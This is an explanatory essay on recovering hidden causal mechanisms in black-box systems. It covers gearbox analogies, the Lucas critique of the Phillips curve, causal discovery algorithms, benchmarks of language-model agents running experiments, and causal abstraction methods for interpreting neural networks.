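# Discovering causal mechanisms in black-box systems to explain and predict their behaviour

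## What does it mean to explain a black box by its mechanism?

An observer can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box system, but the process linking them is hidden or poorly understood. National economies and artificial neural networks are examples. There are two broad ways to predict how such a system will behave. One is to fit a function to past inputs and outputs, called a statistical predictor, without describing the process that links them. The other is to work out the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour, and to predict from that. A mechanistic model describes what happens inside the system, so it can be wrong about the inside even when its outputs are right. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have disagreed for decades about which approach predicts better, and much of the disagreement arises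 because the two sides have different conditions in mind.

### Three gears or five

*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019), a LessWrong essay, uses a gearbox to illustrate the difference between predicting a system's behaviour and knowing its mechanism. A crank sticks out of one side of the box and a wheel out of the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, 30% of which the organisers hold back for testing. The winning entry combines several teams' models and predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately. But it doesn't reveal whether the box holds three gears or five, because both boxes turn the wheel in exactly the same way.

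Suppose a crank drives a wheel through three gears in a row, each on its own axle, with n₁, n₂ and n₃ teeth. Each gear turns the next in the opposite direction, so the second turns at −n₁/n₂ times the speed of the first, and the third at −n₂/n₃ times the speed of the second. Multiplying these ratios cancels n₂, so the wheel turns n₁/n₃ times as fast as the crank, in the same direction. If two more gears were added in the middle, their tooth counts would cancel too. With ideal gears, data on the crank and wheel therefore can't reveal whether the extra gears are there.

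Wentworth's test for a mechanistic (or "gears-level") model is whether someone could prove it false by opening the box, even if it had predicted every visible output correctly. The claim "There are three gears in there" passes this test, but the contest winner fails because it rules out nothing about the inside beyond what the behaviour already rules out. Input-output data alone can therefore narrow down the candidates, but can never fully establish which mechanistic model is right.

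Wentworth gives three reasons to learn about the gears, even for someone who only cares about the wheel. First, looking inside the box provides evidence, and one look at the gears can replace many measurements. Second, knowing the gears helps with inputs outside the observed range, such as when someone attaches a motor to a box that has only been cranked by hand. Third, the system itself may change. For example, the box might have a switch on top that disconnects the gears and that nobody has ever used. Someone who can see what the switch is attached to can work out what it will do, even though the measurements contain no information about it.

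The motor example is a weaker argument than Wentworth suggests. A straight line fitted to the hand-cranked data would extrapolate well to motor speeds because the true relation is a straight line, whereas the flexible blend might give any prediction at those speeds. And someone who knew the gear ratios but not the strength of the teeth could not predict the speed at which the teeth shear. Knowing about the gears gives us a reason to trust the straight line, but only as far as that knowledge goes. The switch is a better example because no choice of curve would have helped.

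### Interventions and distribution shifts

Researchers usually write such a mechanism down as a structural causal model. In the standard definition, which *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) states compactly, this is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes plus noise: Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") and Uᵢ for the noise. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. The right-hand side determines the left, and the equation does not run backwards. For the three-gear box the model might read:

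- crank := whatever the operator does
- gear 1 := crank
- gear 2 := −(n₁/n₂) × gear 1
- gear 3 := −(n₂/n₃) × gear 2
- wheel := gear 3 + a little slippage

An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. For example, someone could lift gear 2 clear of gear 1 and drive it with a separate motor at speed s. In the model, this means replacing the line for gear 2 with "gear 2 := s" and leaving the other lines alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes intervention as this kind of substitution and warns against confusing it with observation. An observer who sees gear 2 turning at speed s in the intact gearbox can work out how fast the crank is turning, but when the motor sets that speed, it gives no information about the crank. In symbols, P(crank | gear 2 = s) and P(crank | do(gear 2 = s)) are different distributions, and passive observation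 directly gives only the first.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone fitted a model and those in which they use it. More hand-cranking by the same people at the same speeds is in-distribution, because the conditions match those of the fitting data. The motor and the thrown switch are out-of-distribution. The motor alters only the top line of the model, so the relation between crank and wheel is unchanged, but the switch alters a line in the middle, so the same crank speed now gives a different wheel speed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) describes a line of research that treats distribution shifts as interventions of this sort. If this is right, someone who has the causal model need only update the few assignments that the intervention changed.

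This is why some models are usually expected to keep predicting well after a shift and others are not, as a table in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) sets out. Physical models (typically differential equations), structural causal models and statistical models all get a "yes" for prediction when new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones. Under a shift or an intervention, the physical and causal models still get a "yes", but the statistical model gets a "no". Only the statistical model gets a "yes" for whether it can be learned from data, and the others get question marks. Those question marks matter because the table rates what a correct causal model can do, and none of that is guaranteed for an incorrect one.

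### Why a neural network is a black box

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, applies a simple function and passes on the results. These intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models have layers containing attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier position, then moves information from those positions to the current one.

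Researchers who have the network on their own machine know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any activation as precisely as they like, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Biologists have nothing close to this access to the systems they study. But nobody wrote the procedure the network follows. An automatic training process adjusted the weights until the outputs came out right, and people don't understand the organisation that emerged. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, therefore attribute the opacity to this learned structure rather than to the architecture that programmers chose beforehand. The quantities that the network uses to produce its output, its internal causal variables, generally don't correspond to single weights or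 single neurons, so researchers have to search for them in a system with billions of parts.

Mechanistic interpretability examines the insides of neural networks, where an explanation can get every output right and the steps wrong, just as a five-gear account can match the outputs of a three-gear box. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They count only the second kind as faithful.

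Kästner and Crook give an example in which examining a system's interior seems to help in practice. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have exposed this mistake, but researchers who investigated the network's interior found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook don't make clear whether the researchers discovered the mistake by studying these neurons or already knew about it when they found them. Only in the first case did the researchers predict the mistake from the mechanism rather than explain it afterwards.

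### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve in economics is the classic case of a statistical relation that stopped holding. It is the pattern that unemployment is low when prices and wages rise fast, and it is named after the economist A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. By the early 1970s the large econometric forecasting models included this trade-off, and simulations with them implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

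Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how such a trade-off could be real in the data and useless for policy. In his model, sellers see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't be sure whether demand for their good has gone up or whether everything is getting dearer. They hedge and produce somewhat more. Across the whole economy, then, output exceeds its normal level only when prices turn out higher than people expected:

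output = normal output + θβ × (price level − expected price level)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to what they take for a real improvement in their own price, and θ is the share of unexpected price variation that does come from individual markets as opposed to general inflation. Now let inflation fluctuate around a steady average π that everybody has got used to. The expected price level is last period's level plus π, and the equation becomes:

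output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − π)

An econometrician with data from such a period correctly estimates a stable slope, θβ, between inflation and output. Suppose the government treats this slope as a tradeoff it can exploit and permanently raises average inflation by five points. Once people have adjusted, π has also risen by five points, and output is no higher than before. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, θ shrinks and the slope changes too.

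Lucas argued that the equations of an econometric model summarise the decisions of people who are trying to do well given their circumstances, which include government policy. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. Another of his examples showed that ignoring this can cause large errors. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects business investment on the assumption that firms regard any credit as permanent. But a credit that firms know to be temporary gives them a reason to bring projects forward while it lasts. Using plausible figures for depreciation and the cost of capital, Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that comes on for one year after an average of five years off would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one.

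Events in the mid-1970s seemed to support Lucas. Inflation and unemployment were both high for several years, which the old Phillips curve did not allow. Wentworth stresses that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already published simple models of individual expectations that predicted this breakdown. If so, this is a strong example of a mechanism predicting correctly out-of-distribution where the fitted relation failed. But it is only one episode, much else was happening in the economy at the time, and Keynesian economists questioned whether Lucas's argument explained the 1970s.

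Lucas claimed less than people often remember. He praised the forecasting record of the models he was attacking and expected it to improve. Forecasters kept the models on track by refitting them often and shifting the intercepts after a run of errors in one direction, which works well for a few quarters ahead. But he argued that this success is no evidence that the models can predict what a new policy would do. He thought his own approach could forecast the effects of a policy that people understand, such as an announced rule, but that no conceivable model could do so for arbitrary and unannounced measures, because nobody can say what people would come to expect.

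### The case for prediction without a mechanism

Statisticians have also made the opposite case. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) also pictures nature as a black box that takes in inputs and produces responses. One culture, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, assumes a particular random process inside the box, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions about nature. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman, who had spent years as a consultant on problems like forecasting smog, belonged to the second culture.

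Breiman's main charge was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism and may have little to do with nature's. Standard tests don't catch the difference. In a simulated problem with seven input variables, they failed to reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Many models also fit equally well but imply different mechanisms. There are some 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and generally many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest, each pointing to different variables as the important ones. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. This is the three-or-five problem again, and here it applies to people who think they have found the mechanism.

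Breiman added that more accurate models are usually harder to understand. On a letter-recognition task, a single, easily read decision tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases. A "random forest", which combines the votes of many trees and is too complex to read, misclassified 3.4%. This is good evidence against insisting on readable models, but a readable model is not the same as a mechanistic one. A reader can see exactly which questions a tree uses and still learn nothing about what causes what. Twenty years later, in *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* (2021), a Cambridge statistician looked back at the essay and judged the boundary between the two cultures to be very blurry.

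A true mechanistic model can predict less accurately than a false one. Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the standard division of expected squared error into noise that no model can remove, the squared bias from having the wrong form of model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error and may accept some bias in return for less variance.

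Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both affect an outcome. A model that omits x₂ is false, but it has one fewer coefficient to estimate. In the result that Shmueli cites, the false model predicts better than the true one whenever σ² > β₂² × S, where σ² is the noise variance, β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and S is the variation in x₂ that x₁ does not account for, summed over the sample. For example, if σ² = 100, β₂ = 0.5 and S = 300, the right-hand side is 75 and the false model predicts better. Doubling the sample roughly doubles S, which raises the right-hand side to about 150, and the true model then predicts better. Noisy data, weak effects, overlapping inputs and small samples therefore all favour the simpler, false model. The result assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so it does not guarantee that the false model will still predict better after someone intervenes in the system.

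Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate dimensions, and that a model can score high on one and low on the other. Sailors navigated by Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy long after astronomers knew it was wrong. Accurate predictions alone are therefore poor evidence that someone has found the mechanism.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Breiman noted that the theory behind algorithmic prediction makes one assumption about the data, that they are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. David Cox, replying in the same journal issue, accepted that a purely empirical approach can be better for tasks like short-term economic forecasting. But he wrote that much prediction is for conditions quite unlike those of the data, such as how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent. Breiman quoted this passage and answered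 "I agree", at least for decisions that have to go ahead without enough data. Wentworth, in turn, concedes that models without gears can predict very well when data are abundant and there is no worry about shifts or changes to the system.

The black-box approach also usually takes less work. Kästner and Crook, who want more mechanistic work on neural networks, admit that it can take far more time and labour than applying ready-made explanation tools. They describe how one team worked out how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated images to find out what each neuron responds to, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, traced the connections back to the input and ran tests with artificial stimuli to exclude rival explanations. They then built a replica with hand-set weights, and its responses closely matched the original's. The procedure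 that some 50,000 parameters carry out could be described in a few English sentences. But this explains only one function in the early layers of one network, and someone who needs predictions for a single stable task has little reason to do that much work.

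## How can a hidden mechanism be recovered from outside the system?

Measuring the speeds of a crank and a wheel can't show whether the gearbox connecting them holds three gears or five, but it can rule out some mechanisms. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a flywheel, which would make the wheel's speed depend on how fast the crank was turning a moment earlier. If the crank's earlier speeds don't help predict the wheel's speed once the crank's current speed is known, the box probably has no flywheel, or only one too small to matter. Causal discovery, inferring which variables cause which from observations, experiments or both, relies heavily on independences like this one.

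### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose an observer records three gauges, A, B and C, on a sealed machine thousands of times. A might drive B, which drives C (a chain, A→B→C). The chain might run the other way (C→B→A), or B might drive both A and C (a fork, A←B→C). In all three cases, A and C are correlated only through B, so they are independent given B, meaning that A carries no information about C among records with the same reading of B.

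Each arrangement corresponds to a way of writing the probability of a set of readings:

- A→B→C: P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b)
- C→B→A: P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b)
- A←B→C: P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b)

By the definition of conditional probability, all three products equal P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b). Any one of these machines can therefore produce every pattern of readings that the other two can. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) point out in *Causal Foundation Models* that two processes with the same observational distribution stay indistinguishable however large the sample.

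The remaining arrangement is the collider, A→B←C, in which A and C both cause B. For example, a car needs both a charged battery and fuel to start. Across all cars, battery charge may be unrelated to fuel level, but among cars that won't start, a charged battery makes an empty tank more likely. In a collider, A and C are independent overall but dependent given B. Chains and forks show the opposite pattern, so observation can distinguish a collider from them. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gives the general rule that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link.

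Now suppose the observer can intervene, setting one gauge's variable high in some trials and low in others.

| Arrangement | What moves when B is set | What moves when A is set |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | C | B and C |
| C→B→A | A | nothing |
| A←B→C | A and C | nothing |
| A→B←C | nothing | B |

Setting the value of B distinguishes all four arrangements in a single experiment, whereas setting the value of A leaves the reversed chain and the fork indistinguishable.

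*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) uses the intervention on A to tell the forward chain from the fork. The paper wrongly describes the two as not Markov equivalent, and this error affects its method, in which a language model answers questions such as "does C change if A is set?" from a written list of correlations instead of a real experiment. The chain and the fork have the same correlations, so the list doesn't contain the answer.

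Observation can reveal more if the investigator assumes more about the machine. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (Janzing, Faller and Vankadara, 2023) cites a result that observations alone determine the direction of every causal arrow if every relation is linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, suppose B := A + noise, where A and the noise are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Predictions of B from A have errors with the same spread at every value of A. Predictions of A from B have tiny errors when B is near 2, because A must then be near 1, and large errors when B is near 1, because A could then be anywhere between 0 and 1. This unevenness shows that B doesn't cause A. If A and the noise both followed bell curves, the errors would be evenly spread in both directions, and observations couldn't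 show which direction was correct.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, extends the reasoning about independences to more variables. Suppose the true mechanism is A→B←C and B→D, and the algorithm has only the readings.

1. **Connect everything.** Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. **Delete edges.** Test each pair for independence, first without holding anything fixed, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Delete the edge whenever a test finds independence, and record which variables separated the pair. A and C are independent from the start, so A–C goes. Given B, D is independent of both A and C, so A–D and C–D go too. This leaves A–B, C–B and B–D.
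3. **Orient colliders.** Find each path X–Y–Z whose ends share no edge. If Y was not needed to separate X from Z, then Y is a collider. A and C were independent without B, so the edges become A→B←C.
4. **Propagate.** The edge B–D can't point towards B, because B would then be a collider between A and D and the previous step would have found it. It must therefore be B→D. Other rules orient an edge when the opposite direction would create a loop.

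Here the PC algorithm recovers the whole mechanism without an experiment. Given data from the chain A→B→C, however, it removes the edge A–C but can't orient the other two, so it returns A–B–C with no arrows. An experimenter can use the undirected edges to see where interventions are needed.

PC is guaranteed to find the right equivalence class only if the true graph has no loops, the independence tests give correct answers, and no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. If a hidden variable affects both A and B, they stay correlated whatever else the algorithm holds fixed, so PC draws an edge between them even if neither affects the other.

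PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection rather than a coincidence of strengths. Suppose B := A + noise and C := B − A + noise. A affects C both directly and through B, but the two effects cancel, so C is independent of A. PC therefore deletes the A–C edge. Since it didn't need B to separate A from C, it then draws B as a collider, which reverses the arrow from B to C. Deb and colleagues note that exact cancellation has zero probability if the strengths are random, although near-cancellation causes problems in small samples. But many systems don't have random strengths. A good thermostat, for example, keeps indoor temperature almost independent of the weather by cancelling the weather's effect.

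A wrong test result in step 2 can also cause errors in every later step. Deb and colleagues generated systems of four to seven variables that satisfied the assumptions, and gave PC only 15 to 50 observations of each system. About 83% of the arrows PC drew were correct, but it found only 10% of the true arrows. The researchers then added interventions, setting the variable with the most undirected edges and checking which of its neighbours shifted. With these, PC found 33% of the true arrows, but the share of its arrows that were correct fell to 67%. The interventions could settle the direction of an edge but couldn't restore an edge that PC had deleted.

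### Pretrained discovery models

Researchers have recently trained neural networks to infer a causal graph from a table of data in one step. They generate artificial systems whose graphs they know, and train the network to recover each graph from the system's data. *Arrow* (2026) describes a network trained on more than 100 million such tasks, with up to 100 variables each. The network in *TabCausal* (2026) also accepts labels that mark which rows came from interventions. *CDFM* (2026) is meant to spare users from choosing an algorithm and checking its assumptions for every new dataset.

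*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 causal discovery methods, seven of them pretrained, on 1,200 simulated systems. 1,000 systems were randomly generated, 100 represented operational processes such as wildfire smoke entering a house, and 100 were built around scientific equations. The F1 score, here out of 100, combines the share of a method's causal arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds. Given 1,000 observations and no interventions, the PC algorithm averaged 31 on the random systems, 33 on the operational ones and 22 on the scientific ones. A deliberately crude control, which orders the variables at random and runs regressions, scored 28, 25 and 20.

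The best pretrained model, FoundCause, scored 62, 63 and 52, much higher than PC, but pretraining doesn't reliably produce such a large improvement. CauScale, also pretrained, scored 41 on the random systems and only 25 and 21 on the others, about the same as the crude control. GIES, a classical method that searches for the graph that best fits the data, scored 48, 55 and 47, higher than most of the pretrained models.

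Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained model may score well partly because its training systems resemble the test systems. Such a model also can't distinguish a chain from a fork when the data fit both equally well, so its answer depends on which arrangement its training made more likely. That bias is useful if the training systems resemble the real one, but otherwise misleading.

### Wolf's dice

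Knowledge of how an object was made can serve the same purpose, and an investigator can state it and argue about it. In the mid-19th century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. The faces came up with slightly different frequencies, but the differences were too large for fair dice. Those frequencies can be used to predict the next roll, but they don't describe the dice. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts how, in 1979, the physicist E. T. Jaynes used them to infer the shape of the dice.

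Jaynes started from what he knew about dice. They are roughly cubes, so any bias should come from a physical asymmetry. The pips are small hollows, so in each pair of opposite faces (1–6, 2–5 and 3–4), the face with more pips has lost more material, which shifts the centre of mass. He also guessed that the last cut would be the hardest for a die-maker to get even, which would leave one axis slightly longer or shorter than the other two.

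Each imperfection would change the frequencies differently. An odd axis would make one pair of opposite faces more or less common than the other pairs, while the pips would make high numbers slightly more common than low ones. Jaynes found both effects in the white die, with 3–4 as the odd axis, and together they explained all of its bias. The six frequencies must add up to one, so only five are independent. The two imperfections accounted for all five, although the data could have contradicted this explanation in three ways.

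Anyone who found Wolf's white die could check this explanation with calipers, because the 3–4 axis should differ from the other two by much more than those two differ from each other. Even with Jaynes's assumptions about how people make dice, not all the dimensions can be worked out from the rolls, and without those assumptions far less could be. He used this outside knowledge in place of experiments on the die, so the reliability of his conclusion depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

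### Predicting data that nobody collected together

Nobody is likely to find Wolf's die, and for most real systems nobody knows the true causal graph or can run every intervention needed to check it. Janzing and colleagues propose a more modest test. Suppose one study measured X and Y, and another measured Y and Z, but nobody has measured X and Z together. A causal model that joins the two studies implies something about how X and Z relate, and a third study can check this by measuring both.

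Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and neither pair has a common cause. Then the full graph must be X→Y→Z, and X and Z are independent given Y. This fixes the joint distribution:

P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) × P(z | y)

If the relations are linear, for example, and the measured correlations are 0.6 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, the chain predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between X and Z. Without the causal assumption, the same two measurements are consistent with any correlation from about −0.39 to 0.99. The causal model therefore gives a specific prediction that a new study could refute.

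Janzing and colleagues treat recovering a hidden mechanism as an ordinary learning problem. Sets of variables measured together serve as training examples, and sets never measured together serve as test cases. Standard learning theory then implies that if a model comes from a small enough class and agrees with many of the measured sets, it will probably be right about most of the unmeasured ones. On this view, a sparse graph that omits weak influences can be more useful than a more accurate graph that includes them.

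The test leaves open some questions that a mechanism is supposed to answer. The fork X←Y→Z predicts the same correlation of 0.3, so a successful prediction supports both graphs, even though they imply different results when someone sets X. Janzing and colleagues accept this limitation because they give up trying to find the one true model. They sketch how some predictions about interventions could also fit their scheme, but someone deciding whether to change X still needs to know the direction of the arrows.

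### Language models as experimenters

Machines have been choosing and running their own experiments since the 2000s. Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes, represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Its designers had to set up the hypotheses in a formal language. A language model can propose hypotheses about almost anything, but it doesn't keep an explicit list of them with their probabilities.

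Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how much this matters. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, black boxes of three types:

- programs that turn a list of integers into one integer
- formal languages, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs, where the model can ask whether the rule allows a given string
- an equation from economics, U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), which gives the value of a basket of goods. The model can ask which of two baskets is worth more and has to work out the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

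In the passive version, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples but stopped improving at about 10. Bayesian inference, which gives every candidate rule a probability and updates it after each example, kept improving up to 100, so the extra examples contained information that GPT-4o failed to use. The comparison is demanding for GPT-4o because earlier researchers had designed the Bayesian algorithms specifically for these problems.

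In the active version, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and then made its own queries for up to 50 rounds. It improved on all three types of black box but still did worse than Bayesian inference. To test whether the queries themselves were better data, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as if they were ordinary observations. GPT-4o did worse this way than when it made the queries itself. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, also gained little from GPT-4o's queries and more from its own.

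One explanation is that a query is most useful to whoever holds the hypothesis it tests. In one run, the black box produced strings of n As, n Bs and 2n Cs, and GPT-4o first concluded that the numbers of As and Bs could differ. It corrected the rule after the black box rejected its test strings with unequal numbers. Those rejections would be of little use to a model that had never made this mistake. But the passive copy also lacked the written analysis that went with the queries, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of reasoning between them.

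The researchers also examined 20 bad failures from the passive version of each task. On programs, 17 of the 20 were "overcomplication", in which the model inferred structure that wasn't in the examples. On equations, 16 were "overlooking", in which it ignored evidence or drew a vague conclusion. On formal languages, 8 were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking, and one was neither. Queries helped most with simple programs and difficult equations. So active testing seems good at removing needless complications from simple rules and at drawing the model's attention to evidence it had overlooked.

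All these queries set only the input, so two programs that give the same output for every input are as hard to tell apart as the two gearboxes.

### What AI agents can discover in 2026

Newer models are much better at finding hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games, and Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, it won 69, so finding the rules was evidently harder for it than playing by them.

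*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in puzzles where the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Without the ability to run code, the best of 18 models solved only 24% of the levels in the private test set. On a separate set, a written statement of the rules raised Opus 5's efficiency score from 59.9 to 97.8, while general advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B gained only 2.1 points from the rules, so it also had trouble applying them.

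The software around a model can make as much difference as the model itself. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write its theory of a game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The software replays every past action through the program and reports any wrong predictions. The agent then searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no real moves. The software carries out the plan and stops if a result differs from the prediction. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where a score of 100 matches first-time human players, Schema raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7 to 99.2, with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, won all 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 19 without it.

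Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games. The score fell from 72.9 to 58.8 when the agent kept its theory in prose rather than code, and to 52.4 when it no longer stopped at wrong predictions. In one game, it assumed it could reuse single-use refuelling stations and continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, until it ran out of energy. By contrast, Geng and colleagues had found that asking GPT-4o to write its hypothesis as a Python program cut its score on the program task from 43.4 to 19.2. The models differ, but a likely reason for the contrast is that Schema's software keeps running its programs against the evidence.

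These games mostly respond the same way every time, and the player chooses every action. Agents do worse when they face noise and misleading correlations. In the small systems built by Deb and colleagues, the PC algorithm with simple interventions had an F1 score of 42.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, though both models are now several releases old. Random graphs scored 23.6. Sonnet did better without interventions, at 36.1, so its experiments seem to have led it to drop some correct arrows.

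In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each agent had about 25 controls to choose from and 15 experiments to find a repair. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in about 53% of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found one in about 51%.

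GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tested a relevant control in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but they tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of their investigations. When two independent causes had reduced the output, no model succeeded in more than 6% of cases. Part of the difficulty was memory, since agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra was shown the full history, it both repaired the system and explained the fault in 56% of cases, up from 41%.

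Chen and colleagues graded the agent's explanation separately from its repair, much as *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's prediction separately from the mechanism it recovers. Only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct account of the cause. In the rest, the agent misidentified the signal that marked the hidden cause, missed some of the misleading correlations, or got the direction of a control's effect wrong.

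## How is the right level of description found for a mechanism inside a neural network?

Agents that experiment on a sealed system have to infer a mechanism they can't see, but researchers with a neural network on their own machine can read its weights. The weights specify exactly how each activation depends on earlier ones, so the full list of weights is already a structural causal model that correctly predicts the result of any intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about the network.

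But the list can have billions of entries, and the only practical way to get a prediction from it is to run the network. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a particular context. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the details, and it is hard to know which ones can be omitted without making the explanation false.

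### Intervening and simplifying in either order

Explanations can be too detailed or not detailed enough. Geiger and colleagues illustrate excessive detail with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson card, saying it did so because the card was crimson wrongly implies that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Zhang (2024) gives an example of too little detail in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*. Researchers once modelled heart disease as an effect of total cholesterol, but experiments seemed to show that a higher total could either increase or decrease the risk. The total combines two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so the result depends on which type went up.

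Causal abstraction gives a precise test for this. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if intervening and then simplifying always gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening:

τ(detailed model after intervention i) = simple model after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. Adding 30 units of LDL and adding 30 units of HDL both translate to "raise total cholesterol by 30". The simple model predicts the same effect for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

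Geiger and colleagues show that when each simple variable stands for its own group of detailed ones, the translation from detailed to simple variables always combines three operations: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into single ones, and merging values, as when crimson and scarlet both become "red".

### A network that adds three numbers

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a simple model is an accurate abstraction of a neural network. They run the network on a base input but replace part of its internal state with the state produced by a source input. They then make the matching swap in the simple model and check whether the two outputs agree.

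*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that one group of neurons, called a site, stores a + b and later layers add c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7).

1. In the simple model, replace the base's a + b with the source's, which is 4 + 5 = 9. Adding the base's c gives 9 + 3 = 12.
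2. Run the network on the source input and record the activations at the site.
3. Run the network on the base input, overwrite the site with the recorded activations, and read the output.

An output of 12 is consistent with the hypothesis. If the site stores b + c instead, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12, later layers add the base's a, and the output is 13. That result would refute the hypothesis, even though the network adds correctly on every ordinary input.

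| What the site really stores | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 13 | 12 |
| a + c | 13 | 12 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The choice of source input determines which sums a test can tell apart. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with the source (4, 5, 6), which can't distinguish a + b from b + c because all three numbers are 3 higher than in the base. The source (4, 5, 7) does distinguish them, but it can't tell b + c from a + c. With digits from 0 to 9 there are a thousand possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, and a true abstraction has to hold for every pair.

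A probe can't replace this test, because it might accurately decode a + b from a site that later layers don't use. A swap at that site would leave the output at 6. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

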